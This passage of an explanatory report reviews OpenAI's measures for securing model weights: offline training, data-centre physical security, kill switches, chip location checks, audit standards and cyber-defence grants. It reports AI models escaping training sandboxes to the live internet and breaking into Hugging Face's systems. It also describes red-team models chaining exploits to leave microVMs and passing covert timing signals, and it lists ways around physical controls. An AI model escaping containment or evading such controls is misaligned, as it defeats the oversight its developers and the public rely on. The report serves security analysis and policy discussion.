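These measures delayed training and required more computing power. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

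SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that Anthropic and Meta had incidents similar to OpenAI's in tests conducted by Irregular, the company that had worked with Anthropic on the design for confidential inference.

### Training without the live internet

The August requirements didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's models reached the internet during a training run through a misconfigured DNS server, which translates website names into network addresses. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that OpenAI then paused its top training work for 11 days, until 1 October. OpenAI had said in August that one compromised service should not be enough to reach the internet, but it was still putting that rule into practice. A misconfigured server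 is a much more ordinary failure than a compromised one, but it seems to have had the same result.

During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Until then, most safety assessments had focused on whether a finished model was safe to release.

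On 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI announced that it had moved this training offline. Its models now search and browse a stored copy of the web. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the live internet* (2026), they also use simulated versions of the internet. A model can still practise searching and following links, but a request for a web page no longer has to leave OpenAI's systems. The likely drawback is that stored pages go out of date and can't respond as a live website would. OpenAI intends to keep this training offline until it has better safeguards.

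Before announcing the change, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models, including a forthcoming version of GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity, try to break through the new boundaries. Constantin reports that the teams used hundreds of billions of tokens trying to get online, cross internal security boundaries and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

They found real flaws. Some combined several bugs to escape from microVMs, the small virtual machines that OpenAI uses as sandboxes. Others sent hidden signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. OpenAI began monitoring for such signals. It also contributed fixes to several widely used open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and gVisor, the program it had chosen in 2024 to isolate its riskier tasks.

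OpenAI said its models found no easy way to escape the isolated network that its monitors would miss. This is the most extensive test of network isolation that OpenAI has described, and it produced fixes that other companies can use. But OpenAI designed the test, supplied the attackers and judged the results. A model better at hacking than any of the attackers might succeed where they failed, and OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about.

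The new environments are not strictly airgapped either. Constantin notes that full isolation is not yet possible because OpenAI still needs some outside connections to run and monitor tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that completely disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would mean placing research teams inside them, "in Iowa or wherever else around the world". According to Ammon News, which quoted his remarks, he doubted that the safety benefits would justify the burden on a company that did this alone. OpenAI avoided much of that burden by cutting the models off from the live web while letting its researchers still reach the models.

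Anthropic made a similar change on 9 October, when it removed live internet access from all its internal evaluations. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed the sandboxing of models during research as part of the company's defence in depth.

The offline rule should also make it harder for human thieves to steal weights from the research environment, because it leaves them fewer connections to use. But the rule covers only training and evaluation. The servers that run ChatGPT also hold weights, and they still have to accept requests from the internet.

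## Physical and operational security of data centres

OpenAI's third measure was to make data centres withstand insiders who might steal from a site, tamper with it or shut it down. It listed both conventional controls and ideas for research. Limiting network speed doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building. A terabyte fits on a solid-state drive about the size of a stick of chewing gum, which a technician could pocket and take out within minutes.

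Others in the industry also worry about physical security. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which 61% of professionals named it as a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40% in 2024 and ahead of ransomware. The survey did not measure how often insiders steal from data centres.

### Guards, searches and two-person rules

OpenAI named six conventional controls without explaining them. Each makes a different act harder for an insider, and each has a weakness.

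| Control | Insider act it hinders | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Fortification | Forcing a way from an office or loading bay into the server hall | Having a job that allows entry |
| Access control | Entering rooms the job doesn't require | Borrowing a badge or getting a different assignment |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | Opening a server or attaching a device unseen | Doing it during a scheduled repair |
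| Ban on data-bearing devices | Carrying weights out on a drive or phone | Hiding a very small drive, or bribing whoever searches bags |
| Destruction of data | Taking a discarded disk that still holds weights | Swapping the disk before anyone destroys it |
| Two-person rule | Doing any of these things alone | Recruiting the second person |

If a server's disks are encrypted, a thief gains much less from stealing one than from spending a few minutes with the server while it is running. In that time, the thief could fit an interposer, a circuit board that sits under a memory module, to capture secrets from memory. Cameras would record a technician replacing a module, but probably wouldn't show whether there was an interposer under the new one. A second technician who knows what the part should look like might notice it.

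The two-person rule is therefore probably the most valuable item on the list for protecting running servers, but it takes a lot of labour. If a site had 10,000 servers and each needed a hands-on repair every two years, technicians would open about 14 servers a day, and each repair would need two people.

### Checking the supply chain

An attacker can avoid the guards by altering a server before it reaches the data centre, in a factory, a warehouse or a lorry. OpenAI's first research idea was better verification of the supply chain. Manufacturers could, for example, sign a list of each server's components, and the data centre could check the delivered server against it. GPUs with built-in keys suit this well because a substitute can't easily imitate them.

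An interposer has no key and wouldn't appear on the list. To find one, inspectors have to open the server and compare it with a known good example, or X-ray it. Checking a sample isn't enough, because a thief may need only one altered server. If inspectors open one server in ten, a single altered machine has a 90% chance of being missed.

Inspecting every server might be affordable, however. At half an hour each, 10,000 servers would take 5,000 hours, or roughly two and a half years of one person's work, which would cost little compared with the servers. It would be harder to know what to look for and to repeat the check whenever someone fits a spare part.

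### Switches that isolate or wipe a site

OpenAI also suggested remote "kill switches" that would isolate a data centre or wipe its data after unauthorised access or a suspected compromise. To isolate a site, the operator would cut its outside network connections. An intruder could then no longer send data out over the network, but could still physically remove it.

The switch could also wipe the model's weights. Overwriting a terabyte at 5 gigabytes per second takes more than three minutes for each copy. Deleting the key to an encrypted copy is almost instant and makes the file unreadable, unless someone has another copy of the key. Servers running the model would still hold readable weights in memory, so the switch would also have to clear that memory or cut their power. It could not recover weights that had already been copied out of the data centre.

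False alarms are a serious drawback. If a site suffers a real intrusion once a century, and the switch detects nine intrusions in ten but also misfires once a year, only about one activation in 112 would be genuine. Reducing misfires to one a decade would improve that to about one in 12. Each false alarm would interrupt the service, perhaps for much longer than it takes to reload the model, because staff would first have to confirm that nobody had broken in.

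An attacker might also trigger the switch deliberately. A government that couldn't steal a rival's model might try to shut it down instead, and a single switch covering every site would be an obvious target. Separate switches for each site would limit the damage. Requiring two people to approve an activation makes sabotage harder but gives a thief more time. It would make sense to let one person isolate a site, which is easy to reverse, and require two to wipe it.

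The intruder could try to cut the switch's connection first. A design that wiped the site whenever it lost contact with headquarters would prevent this, but then an ordinary network failure could also wipe it.

OpenAI's remaining idea was a tamper-evident system that automatically isolates equipment or wipes data. Some of the hardware modules that guard root keys already erase their keys when opened. A sensor in a server's case could likewise erase the server's keys and clear its GPUs' memory. Before a planned repair, staff would move the work elsewhere and delete the server's keys, then inspect the machine before giving it new ones. That requires spare servers and slows repairs. But a false alarm would disable only one server, so this is more practical than a switch for a whole data centre. The sensors would also make the interposer attacks on TEEs harder.

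### Switches built into chips

OpenAI's 2024 post proposed kill switches only for data centres, not for individual chips. A data centre's switch is controlled by its operator, or by a tenant whose contract allows its use. A switch built into a chip works wherever the chip goes, and the manufacturer or a government could control it.

In August 2025 NVIDIA rejected building kill switches or backdoors into chips. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by its chief security officer David Reber, says that NVIDIA's GPUs have none of these and never should. Its main argument is that a hidden way to disable GPUs would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, in hardware that also runs medical scanners and air traffic systems. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the statement came after a Chinese regulator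 summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in its chips.

NVIDIA cites the Clipper Chip as a historical example. The US government introduced this encryption chip in 1993 with built-in government access, and researchers found flaws that could let others tamper with it. NVIDIA accepts features such as remote wiping on a phone because they are optional software that the user controls. OpenAI's site switch is acceptable by that test.

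NVIDIA had a commercial reason to reassure customers in China, but its security argument against any switch the owner can't control is still good. The argument is weaker against a feature that only reports information. NVIDIA can already revoke its chips' certificates, which is a milder form of control.

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, has since gone further than the 2024 post by calling for kill switches in AI hardware. In a speech described in TechRadar's *The models are really devious*, he argued that they are needed because safety software is built on the assumption that the hardware beneath it will behave properly. He was worried about misbehaving models rather than the thieves and saboteurs that the 2024 post addressed.

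US legislators introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The bill would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls*, from Representative Lieu's office. A company could comply using its own software, without any special feature in the chips.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

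The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some way to show whether smugglers had diverted them, particularly to China. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several options. Inspectors could visit the approved site, a US-based company could certify that it still controls the chips, or the chips could answer a location check from a trusted "landmark" server.

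The location check relies on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so a chip that responds within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres from the server checking it. If the server is in Singapore, a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, can't respond in less than about 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the response but can't speed it up, so they can't make the chip appear closer than it is. The chip also has to sign its response, or another machine near the server could reply for it. A chip in a permitted location may appear too far away if its network is slow, and a chip kept offline won't respond at all.

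The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that location checks would let the US export more chips. Without them, it says, export officials must either impose broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese products, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. It also says the checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA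 already offers Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that could show customers which country their chips are in.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

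Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the committee's version for letting the Commerce Department choose a single mechanism, which could be "periodic" inspections. Owners who know when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand. She also objects that the department would have up to a year to impose the first requirement. The passage she quotes covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, and the mechanism it describes would verify whether chips had been diverted, not disable them.

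The bill had not become law by 5 December 2026. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that a Senate package of amendments would include it. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip export bills that committee members wanted in the final package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

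Foster intends to propose a stricter bill in 2027. Newsroom America reports that it would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, and that a chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. Critics of OpenAI's 2024 post feared something close to this, though OpenAI had not proposed it.

### What OpenAI discloses about its sites

OpenAI has described security at Stargate only in general terms. Its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) promises advanced access controls, comprehensive monitoring, cryptographic protection and secure supply chains, and says physical safeguards will develop alongside the models. It doesn't mention kill switches or tamper detection. It describes continuous simulated attacks by the security company SpecterOps on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production environments, but doesn't say whether the testers have tried to enter a building.

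OpenAI's job advertisements are more specific. The one for a *Data Center Physical Security Regional Lead* mentions vehicle controls, barriers, cameras and man traps, which are small rooms whose two doors can't open at the same time. The lead would also audit sites and train their security teams. A *Data Center Physical Security Systems Engineer* would define the company's standards for access control, surveillance and intrusion detection across its sites. The advertisements show that OpenAI wants these measures, but they don't confirm that it has installed them.

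More is known about secrecy in OpenAI's offices. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, describes a policy of "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office spaces. Some staff found the rules almost unworkable, and the company later refined them. Such rules protect research secrets better than they protect files stored in a distant data centre.

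An outsider can't tell which of the six conventional controls operate at any particular site, whether they work, or whether a rented site is as secure as one that OpenAI owns. The lack of detail isn't evidence of weak security, since publishing guards' schedules or camera positions would help thieves. But OpenAI could disclose whether independent testers had tried to enter its data centres, and how far they got, without helping thieves much.

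OpenAI's public commitments on data centres have mostly concerned matters other than security. Those of 5 November 2026 cover electricity costs, the power grid, jobs and noise. According to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI also promised not to use non-disclosure agreements with local officials, with narrow exceptions that include "legitimate security information". The article does not otherwise mention security.

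OpenAI also won't control every data centre it uses. It says SB Energy will build, own and run a large one in Ohio, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years. If OpenAI wanted a kill switch there, or two technicians at every repair, it would presumably have to secure that in its contract. OpenAI has promised a yearly public report on the site, which will cover hiring, community investment, water and energy.

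### Sites abroad

OpenAI has made firmer promises about foreign sites. In its May 2025 security paper for OpenAI for Countries, it promises to approve all access itself and to continuously oversee everyone who has it. It will also assess the risks of each new model deployment beforehand, because its Preparedness Framework may rule out some models in some places.

The paper doesn't specify which models or countries those are, or what would make a site unacceptable. It also doesn't specify whether "access" includes a local technician who can open a server but has no login. If it doesn't, OpenAI could approve every account without knowing who could tamper with the machines. A host government could also order the site's owner to let government agents in without OpenAI's approval.

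The 2024 list of controls hardly addressed military attack, which has since become a danger to data centres. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and a month later Iran's armed forces named the planned Stargate site near Abu Dhabi as a target. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report that the Emirates were redesigning the project as a network of smaller sites. Planners were discussing underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and air defences, but Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had approved the new design.

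MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reports that OpenAI was supposed to be the first tenant but had not signed a lease by September. If OpenAI does move in, spreading the service over several sites would make it harder to destroy with missiles, but every site with a copy of the weights would need its own guards and technicians.

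## Audit and compliance standards for AI infrastructure

A developer that rents space in a data centre can't watch every guard and repair, so it relies partly on auditors. OpenAI's fourth measure was that AI infrastructure "must be audited for and compliant with applicable security standards". OpenAI expected companies to keep using the general standards and to add new ones written for AI. It named the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Safety Initiative and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as possible sources of the new standards. Both organisations have since published controls that cover model weights, but neither offers a test of whether a government could steal the weights.

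### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 establish

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on how a service company protects its systems. The company describes its controls, such as closing a departing employee's accounts within a day, and the auditor judges them against criteria from the US accountants' professional body. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months and lists the cases where they did not.

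ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To earn a certificate, a company has to identify its risks, decide what to do about each one, choose controls and keep reviewing them. An outside body audits this system, checks it again every year and renews the certificate every three years.

These audits are good at catching neglect, such as old accounts that nobody closed. But the company largely decides which systems the audits cover, and neither standard specifies how capable an attacker the controls must stop. The auditor mainly checks that the company does what it says it does, rather than trying to break in and steal something.

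Auditors also work from samples. Suppose a company approves 1,000 requests for access to sensitive systems in a year, one of them from an impostor, and the auditor examines 25. The auditor has a 2.5% chance of picking the impostor's request. The sample may be large enough to show that approvals generally work, but a thief needs only one wrongly approved request to get in. With attestation, by contrast, a program can check a machine's evidence every time the machine starts, though only for the things the chip can measure.

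Microsoft's Azure cloud had a SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certification in July 2025, when Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in its identity service. An auditor checking a sample of approvals would have been unlikely to find the flaw.

OpenAI's SOC 2 Type II report covers ChatGPT's business products and the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. OpenAI says the audit assessed security and confidentiality. The servers behind these products hold model weights, so the auditor presumably examined some of the controls protecting those weights. OpenAI doesn't mention its research supercomputers in the stated scope, and it was still exploring compliance regimes for them in June 2024.

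OpenAI has been moving from six-month to twelve-month audit periods and expected its next SOC 2 report in the third quarter of 2026. It also holds certificates for ISO 27001, ISO 27701 (privacy) and ISO 42001 (a newer standard for managing AI). OpenAI says its ISO 42001 certificate covers its models as well as its products. But that standard is about how a company governs its AI, so a certificate is little evidence of how hard the weights are to copy.

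### The Cloud Security Alliance's AI controls

The Cloud Security Alliance published its AI Controls Matrix in 2025 and updated it in 2026. The new version has 247 controls in 18 domains. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) lists protecting weights among the purposes of the Model Security domain.

The 13 controls in that domain would do little to prevent theft. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explains how to audit them. Developers have to compare checksums of saved models at least once a year, and check a cryptographic signature whenever a model changes hands or is loaded from storage. These checks can detect changes to the weights but not copying, because copying a file doesn't change its checksum. Most of the other controls concern documentation, hostile inputs and failures.

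The protections against theft are mostly in the matrix's general sections. An encryption control requires developers to protect data in storage, in transit and, "where applicable", in use. The guidelines list 12 checks for auditors to make on this control, such as whether the developer encrypts stored weights with an approved algorithm. None of the 12 covers protection of the weights in memory while the model runs, so an auditor could complete them all without asking about confidential computing.

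Some of the other checks are more useful. Auditors should confirm that a developer's SOC 2 or ISO audits cover its training environments, which would answer the question about OpenAI's supercomputers. They should also check that the developer can match records of who entered a data centre with records of who accessed its models. Matching these records could help investigators trace a technician who tampered with a server.

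The guidelines are not entirely finished. The entry on safe file formats is meant for model developers but describes the duties of orchestration services, which connect models to applications.

Companies can publish their assessment results through STAR for AI, a programme the Cloud Security Alliance launched in October 2025. Its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* sets out two levels. At Level 1, a company assesses itself with a questionnaire, now 320 questions long, and can have software check its answers. Level 2 requires an outside audit, which can build on ISO 27001, ISO 42001 or SOC 2. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and the software companies Sierra and Zendesk have made submissions.

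OpenAI has an entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry, but the entry uses an older questionnaire. *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* describes a set of yes-or-no questions about general cloud controls. The badge on OpenAI's website labels the entry a self-assessment.

New AI standards often leave data-centre security to older, general ones. Bregkou compared the matrix with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, and found that AIUC-1 had no equivalent for 104 of the 247 controls. By design, it leaves 97 of those, including physical security, to standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. A developer could therefore hold several AI certificates and still depend on the same general audits for the security of its buildings.

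The Alliance is also adding a Catastrophic Risk Annex in stages until December 2027. Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* describes the annex as mainly about loss of human oversight and uncontrolled AI systems.

### NIST's guidance on weights

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extended NIST's general advice on secure software to AI. NIST published it as SP 800-218A in July 2024, less than three months after OpenAI's post.

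It is more specific about weights than the Alliance's matrix. It recommends that developers allow only indirect access to weights, consider preventing all human access, store weights separately from training data, and monitor them continuously. Developers should also add protections in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, approval by several people, and airgapped environments. Preventing all human access goes further than anything OpenAI proposed in May 2024 and resembles the vault that Miles Brundage later described.

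But the guidance is voluntary. Booth and colleagues call it "not a checklist" and expect organisations to adapt it or leave parts out, so an auditor has no fixed standard to apply. It also excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems. It therefore doesn't cover the servers that run ChatGPT, although OpenAI's 2024 argument was largely about the danger of keeping weights on such servers.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had commissioned the guidance. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST kept the guidance and is using it in a more detailed project. US federal agencies already have to use SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls. In the new project, NIST is writing "overlays", which select and adapt controls from the catalogue for particular kinds of AI system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that the overlay for AI developers would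 link the catalogue to the practices in SP 800-218A, which would give auditors specific controls to check.

The developer overlay doesn't exist yet. In a January outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June and finish the series in 2027. NIST's web page for the project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on 20 October and still listed that outline as the latest document. The update changed the project's name because a new executive order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

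The outline's baseline may also be too low for frontier models. It covers predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machine breakdowns or screen job applicants. It assumes that a breach would have a "moderate" impact, NIST's category for serious harm that falls short of severe or catastrophic. NIST has said it will reconsider that assumption, which would be hard to defend for the weights of a model like OpenAI's Astra.

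### RAND's security levels

RAND's May 2024 report on securing model weights starts from what attackers can do, so it is a much better measure of protection against theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND proposed five security levels, each with its own protective measures.

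| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The top level assumes an attack on the scale of 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of what is publicly known.

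According to SecurityWeek, RAND wanted a strict form of confidential computing, in which secure hardware decrypts the weights for processing and never lets the decrypted weights leave. NVIDIA's H100 doesn't meet that description. RAND thought the necessary measures could take five years to put in place, or until about 2029. It also concluded that protecting a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers "is currently not feasible".

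No recognised scheme certifies developers or infrastructure providers against RAND's levels. The nearest thing is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard written as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. The goal is for AI companies to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

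Under the draft, the weights would stay in "enclaves" inside an airgapped network. The hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave, and anything too large for that limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. Connections between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one wouldn't expose the traffic. The buildings would have to meet US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence.

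Thiergart and colleagues also list limitations of current accelerators. The accelerators rely on the processor's TEE, and their protections don't cover physical attacks. Current systems also have no mechanism to stop a thief from extracting the weights by combining several programs that the developer had approved individually.

As written, the draft wouldn't provide independent certification. The company's own chief security officer or the site's manager would decide whether a facility met the building rules. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, and several Anthropic employees, but Thiergart and colleagues say being named doesn't imply endorsement.

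The draft also avoids the problem RAND considered unsolved, because its network is for training and internal use and doesn't have to accept requests from the public. Thiergart and colleagues argue that as AI begins to automate AI research, more of a model's value will come from work inside the company, whereas in 2024 OpenAI thought nearly all of the value came from online use. A company that wanted to sell access to the same model would still need another way to protect the copies serving customers.

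Even SL5 would not protect everything a rival might want. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five security levels for research methods and know-how. A person could pass on some of this knowledge in a short conversation.

### What the law now asks

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply.

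A company that signs the Code must set a security goal naming the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects. An appendix lists protections for unpublished model weights, including encryption in storage and in transit, a register of every place that holds a copy, and confidential computing "as appropriate" for weights in use. A company can substitute other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

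The register may be harder to keep than it sounds. *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website about protecting data centres and weights, mentions that researchers sometimes still have weights on their laptops.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification, but the law sets no minimum level of security. The state can fine a developer for breaking its published promises, which gives companies a reason to promise little or write vaguely.

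The two also differ on when a company has to report a theft. Under the Code, companies have five days to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious breach such as the theft of weights. California's law counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if somebody is injured or killed as a result. Neither requires the company to tell the public about a theft.

### OpenAI's framework compared with its 2024 proposals

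OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to satisfy both sets of rules. The framework's headings on protecting weights closely follow the Code's appendix. The table compares the framework's protections with the six measures from 2024.

| Measure in 2024 | What the 2026 framework lists | What it doesn't mention |
|---|---|---|
| I. Trusted computing | Encryption in storage and in transit | Encryption in use, attestation, weights that only approved chips can decrypt |
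| II. Network and tenant isolation | Sandboxes for running models, and limits on outgoing traffic by default | Separation from other tenants and from the provider's engineers |
| III. Physical security | Access controls and inspections where the weights are hosted | Kill switches, tamper detection, supply chain checks |
| IV. Audits | SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001, other internal and external assessments | Audits against a security standard written for AI |
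| V. AI for cyber defence | Continuous monitoring, and a search for unusual activity by staff | Any use of AI in that monitoring |
| VI. Resilience and research | Layered controls, simulated attacks, penetration tests, a scheme for reporting flaws | Test results, research into defeating the newer protections |

OpenAI says the list is not exhaustive, and other documents fill some of the gaps. Its August 2026 requirements for isolating models are far more detailed than the framework's line about sandboxes. But OpenAI offers regulators the framework as its account of how it protects weights. Nearly everything in it is conventional security, and it omits the more ambitious ideas from 2024.

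The 2026 framework says that OpenAI limits the rate of access to weights through internal interfaces, a useful addition that the company's June 2024 description lacked. It gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

The framework also doesn't specify which attackers the protections should stop, and it doesn't mention RAND's levels. The EU may have more detail, since OpenAI describes the framework as a public summary of its security plans under the Code. Without that detail, outsiders can learn that OpenAI encrypts its weights and passes its audits, but not whether it considers itself ready for an attack by a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

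OpenAI can also set its own conditions for suppliers. Its *Supplier security measures* require them to create and keep audit records for the systems, networks and supporting infrastructure they use to provide their services. These activity logs would help OpenAI investigate a break-in, but they do not replace an independent inspection.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish its findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. It is unclear whether any of those scopes includes infrastructure. The four are known mainly for testing models' behaviour and studying their internal workings. Checking whether a technician could copy the weights would take different skills, and access to the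 data centres.

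## AI for cyber defence and the Cybersecurity Grant Program

The fifth measure, using AI for cyber defence, was meant for security teams everywhere, including those guarding model weights. OpenAI wrote that AI "has the potential to level the playing field between attackers and defenders". It thought defenders were behind because they struggle to collect and analyse the signs of an attack, and because many organisations can't afford a sophisticated security programme. A language model could help a small team do more by reading logs and taking over routine work.

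OpenAI made modest use of its own models for cyber defence in 2024. The models analysed security logs too large for people to read, and OpenAI had built GPT-4 into AccessManager, its tool for giving staff narrow permissions. OpenAI gave no figures for attacks caught or permissions narrowed, so it's hard to tell how much either use helped.

### A million dollars in small grants

OpenAI also paid outsiders to work on AI for defence through its Cybersecurity Grant Program, which it launched with $1 million in June 2023, before it proposed the six measures. It wanted to help defenders and to develop ways to measure how good AI models are at cybersecurity. OpenAI argued that defenders have the advantage of being able to coordinate, in response to the old saying that they must be right every time while attackers need to be right only once.

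Grants came in increments of $10,000, so the fund could pay for at most 100 grants. Recipients could get money, API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models) or an equivalent. OpenAI strongly preferred practical tools and methods, wouldn't consider offensive projects, and wanted grantees to share their work for the greatest public benefit. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023), applicants kept the intellectual property in their proposals but couldn't sell credits or exchange them for cash. The terms didn't require grantees to report their results.

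Most of the 16 topics OpenAI suggested concerned software and analysis, such as sorting security alerts, patching flaws automatically, building decoys for attackers and moving old code to safer programming languages. One was to "develop or improve confidential compute on GPUs", so OpenAI was looking for outside help with this technology 11 months before it put trusted computing first on its list of measures.

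By June 2024 the programme had received over 600 applications. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) describes eight of the projects it supported, seven of which had little to do with hardware:

- David Wagner's laboratory at UC Berkeley worked on defences against prompt injection, and Adam Breuer's at Dartmouth on stopping attackers from reconstructing private training data by questioning a model.
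- A Boston University team tried to make language models better at finding and fixing flaws in code. The company Coguard used AI to detect badly configured software.
- Alvaro Cardenas's group at UC Santa Cruz explored agents that respond to network intruders on their own. Researchers at MIT studied how models could automate authorised test attacks and solve hacking exercises.
- Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro created a workshop and free tools for students, journalists and investigators, including people who investigate atrocities.

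Most of these descriptions are about work in progress, so they show what OpenAI chose to support but give little evidence of what the funding achieved.

### Mithril Security's project

The eighth grant went to Mithril Security, a Paris company that builds confidential computing tools. Mithril's Daniel Huynh argued in *Mithril Security is supported by OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant to build Confidential AI* that defenders might adopt AI more slowly than attackers because they can't safely send sensitive data to an AI provider. The grant would pay for a system in which even the provider's administrators couldn't read that data.

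When Mithril began redesigning its software for GPUs in 2023, it could not get an NVIDIA GPU with confidential computing. Mithril's Raphaël Millet, in *Mithril Security Summer Update*, describes the workaround, which relied on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). This is a security chip that keeps a record of the software a computer starts. Each time the computer loads a component, it computes the component's hash and the TPM updates a register:

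new value = hash(old value, component's hash)

Software can add to this record but can't erase an entry while the machine is running. Changing a component, or the order in which components load, will almost certainly change the final value. The TPM signs the values so that someone elsewhere can check them.

Cloud customers usually get a virtual TPM, which is software that imitates the chip. The cloud provider's hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines, protects the virtual TPM from the customer's software.

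Mithril Security's *Quick tour for BlindLlama-v2 OpenAI* (2023) explains how the system works on Azure:

1. The developer builds a minimal operating system with no command line or remote login. A second disk holds the model, the programs that serve it and the network rules.
2. Mithril's tools calculate the measurements that an unaltered machine should produce. Some TPM registers cover the firmware and one covers the core of the operating system. A single hash covers every file on the second disk, including the weights.
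3. The developer starts the virtual machine, and the virtual TPM records what it actually loads.
4. The user's software requests the signed measurements and compares them with the expected ones. If they match, it opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. Otherwise it refuses to connect.

The network rules let prompts in and let only the model's answers out. They are part of what the user checks, so an administrator who loosened them would make the attestation fail. The code is open source, so outsiders can inspect it and compute the expected measurements themselves.

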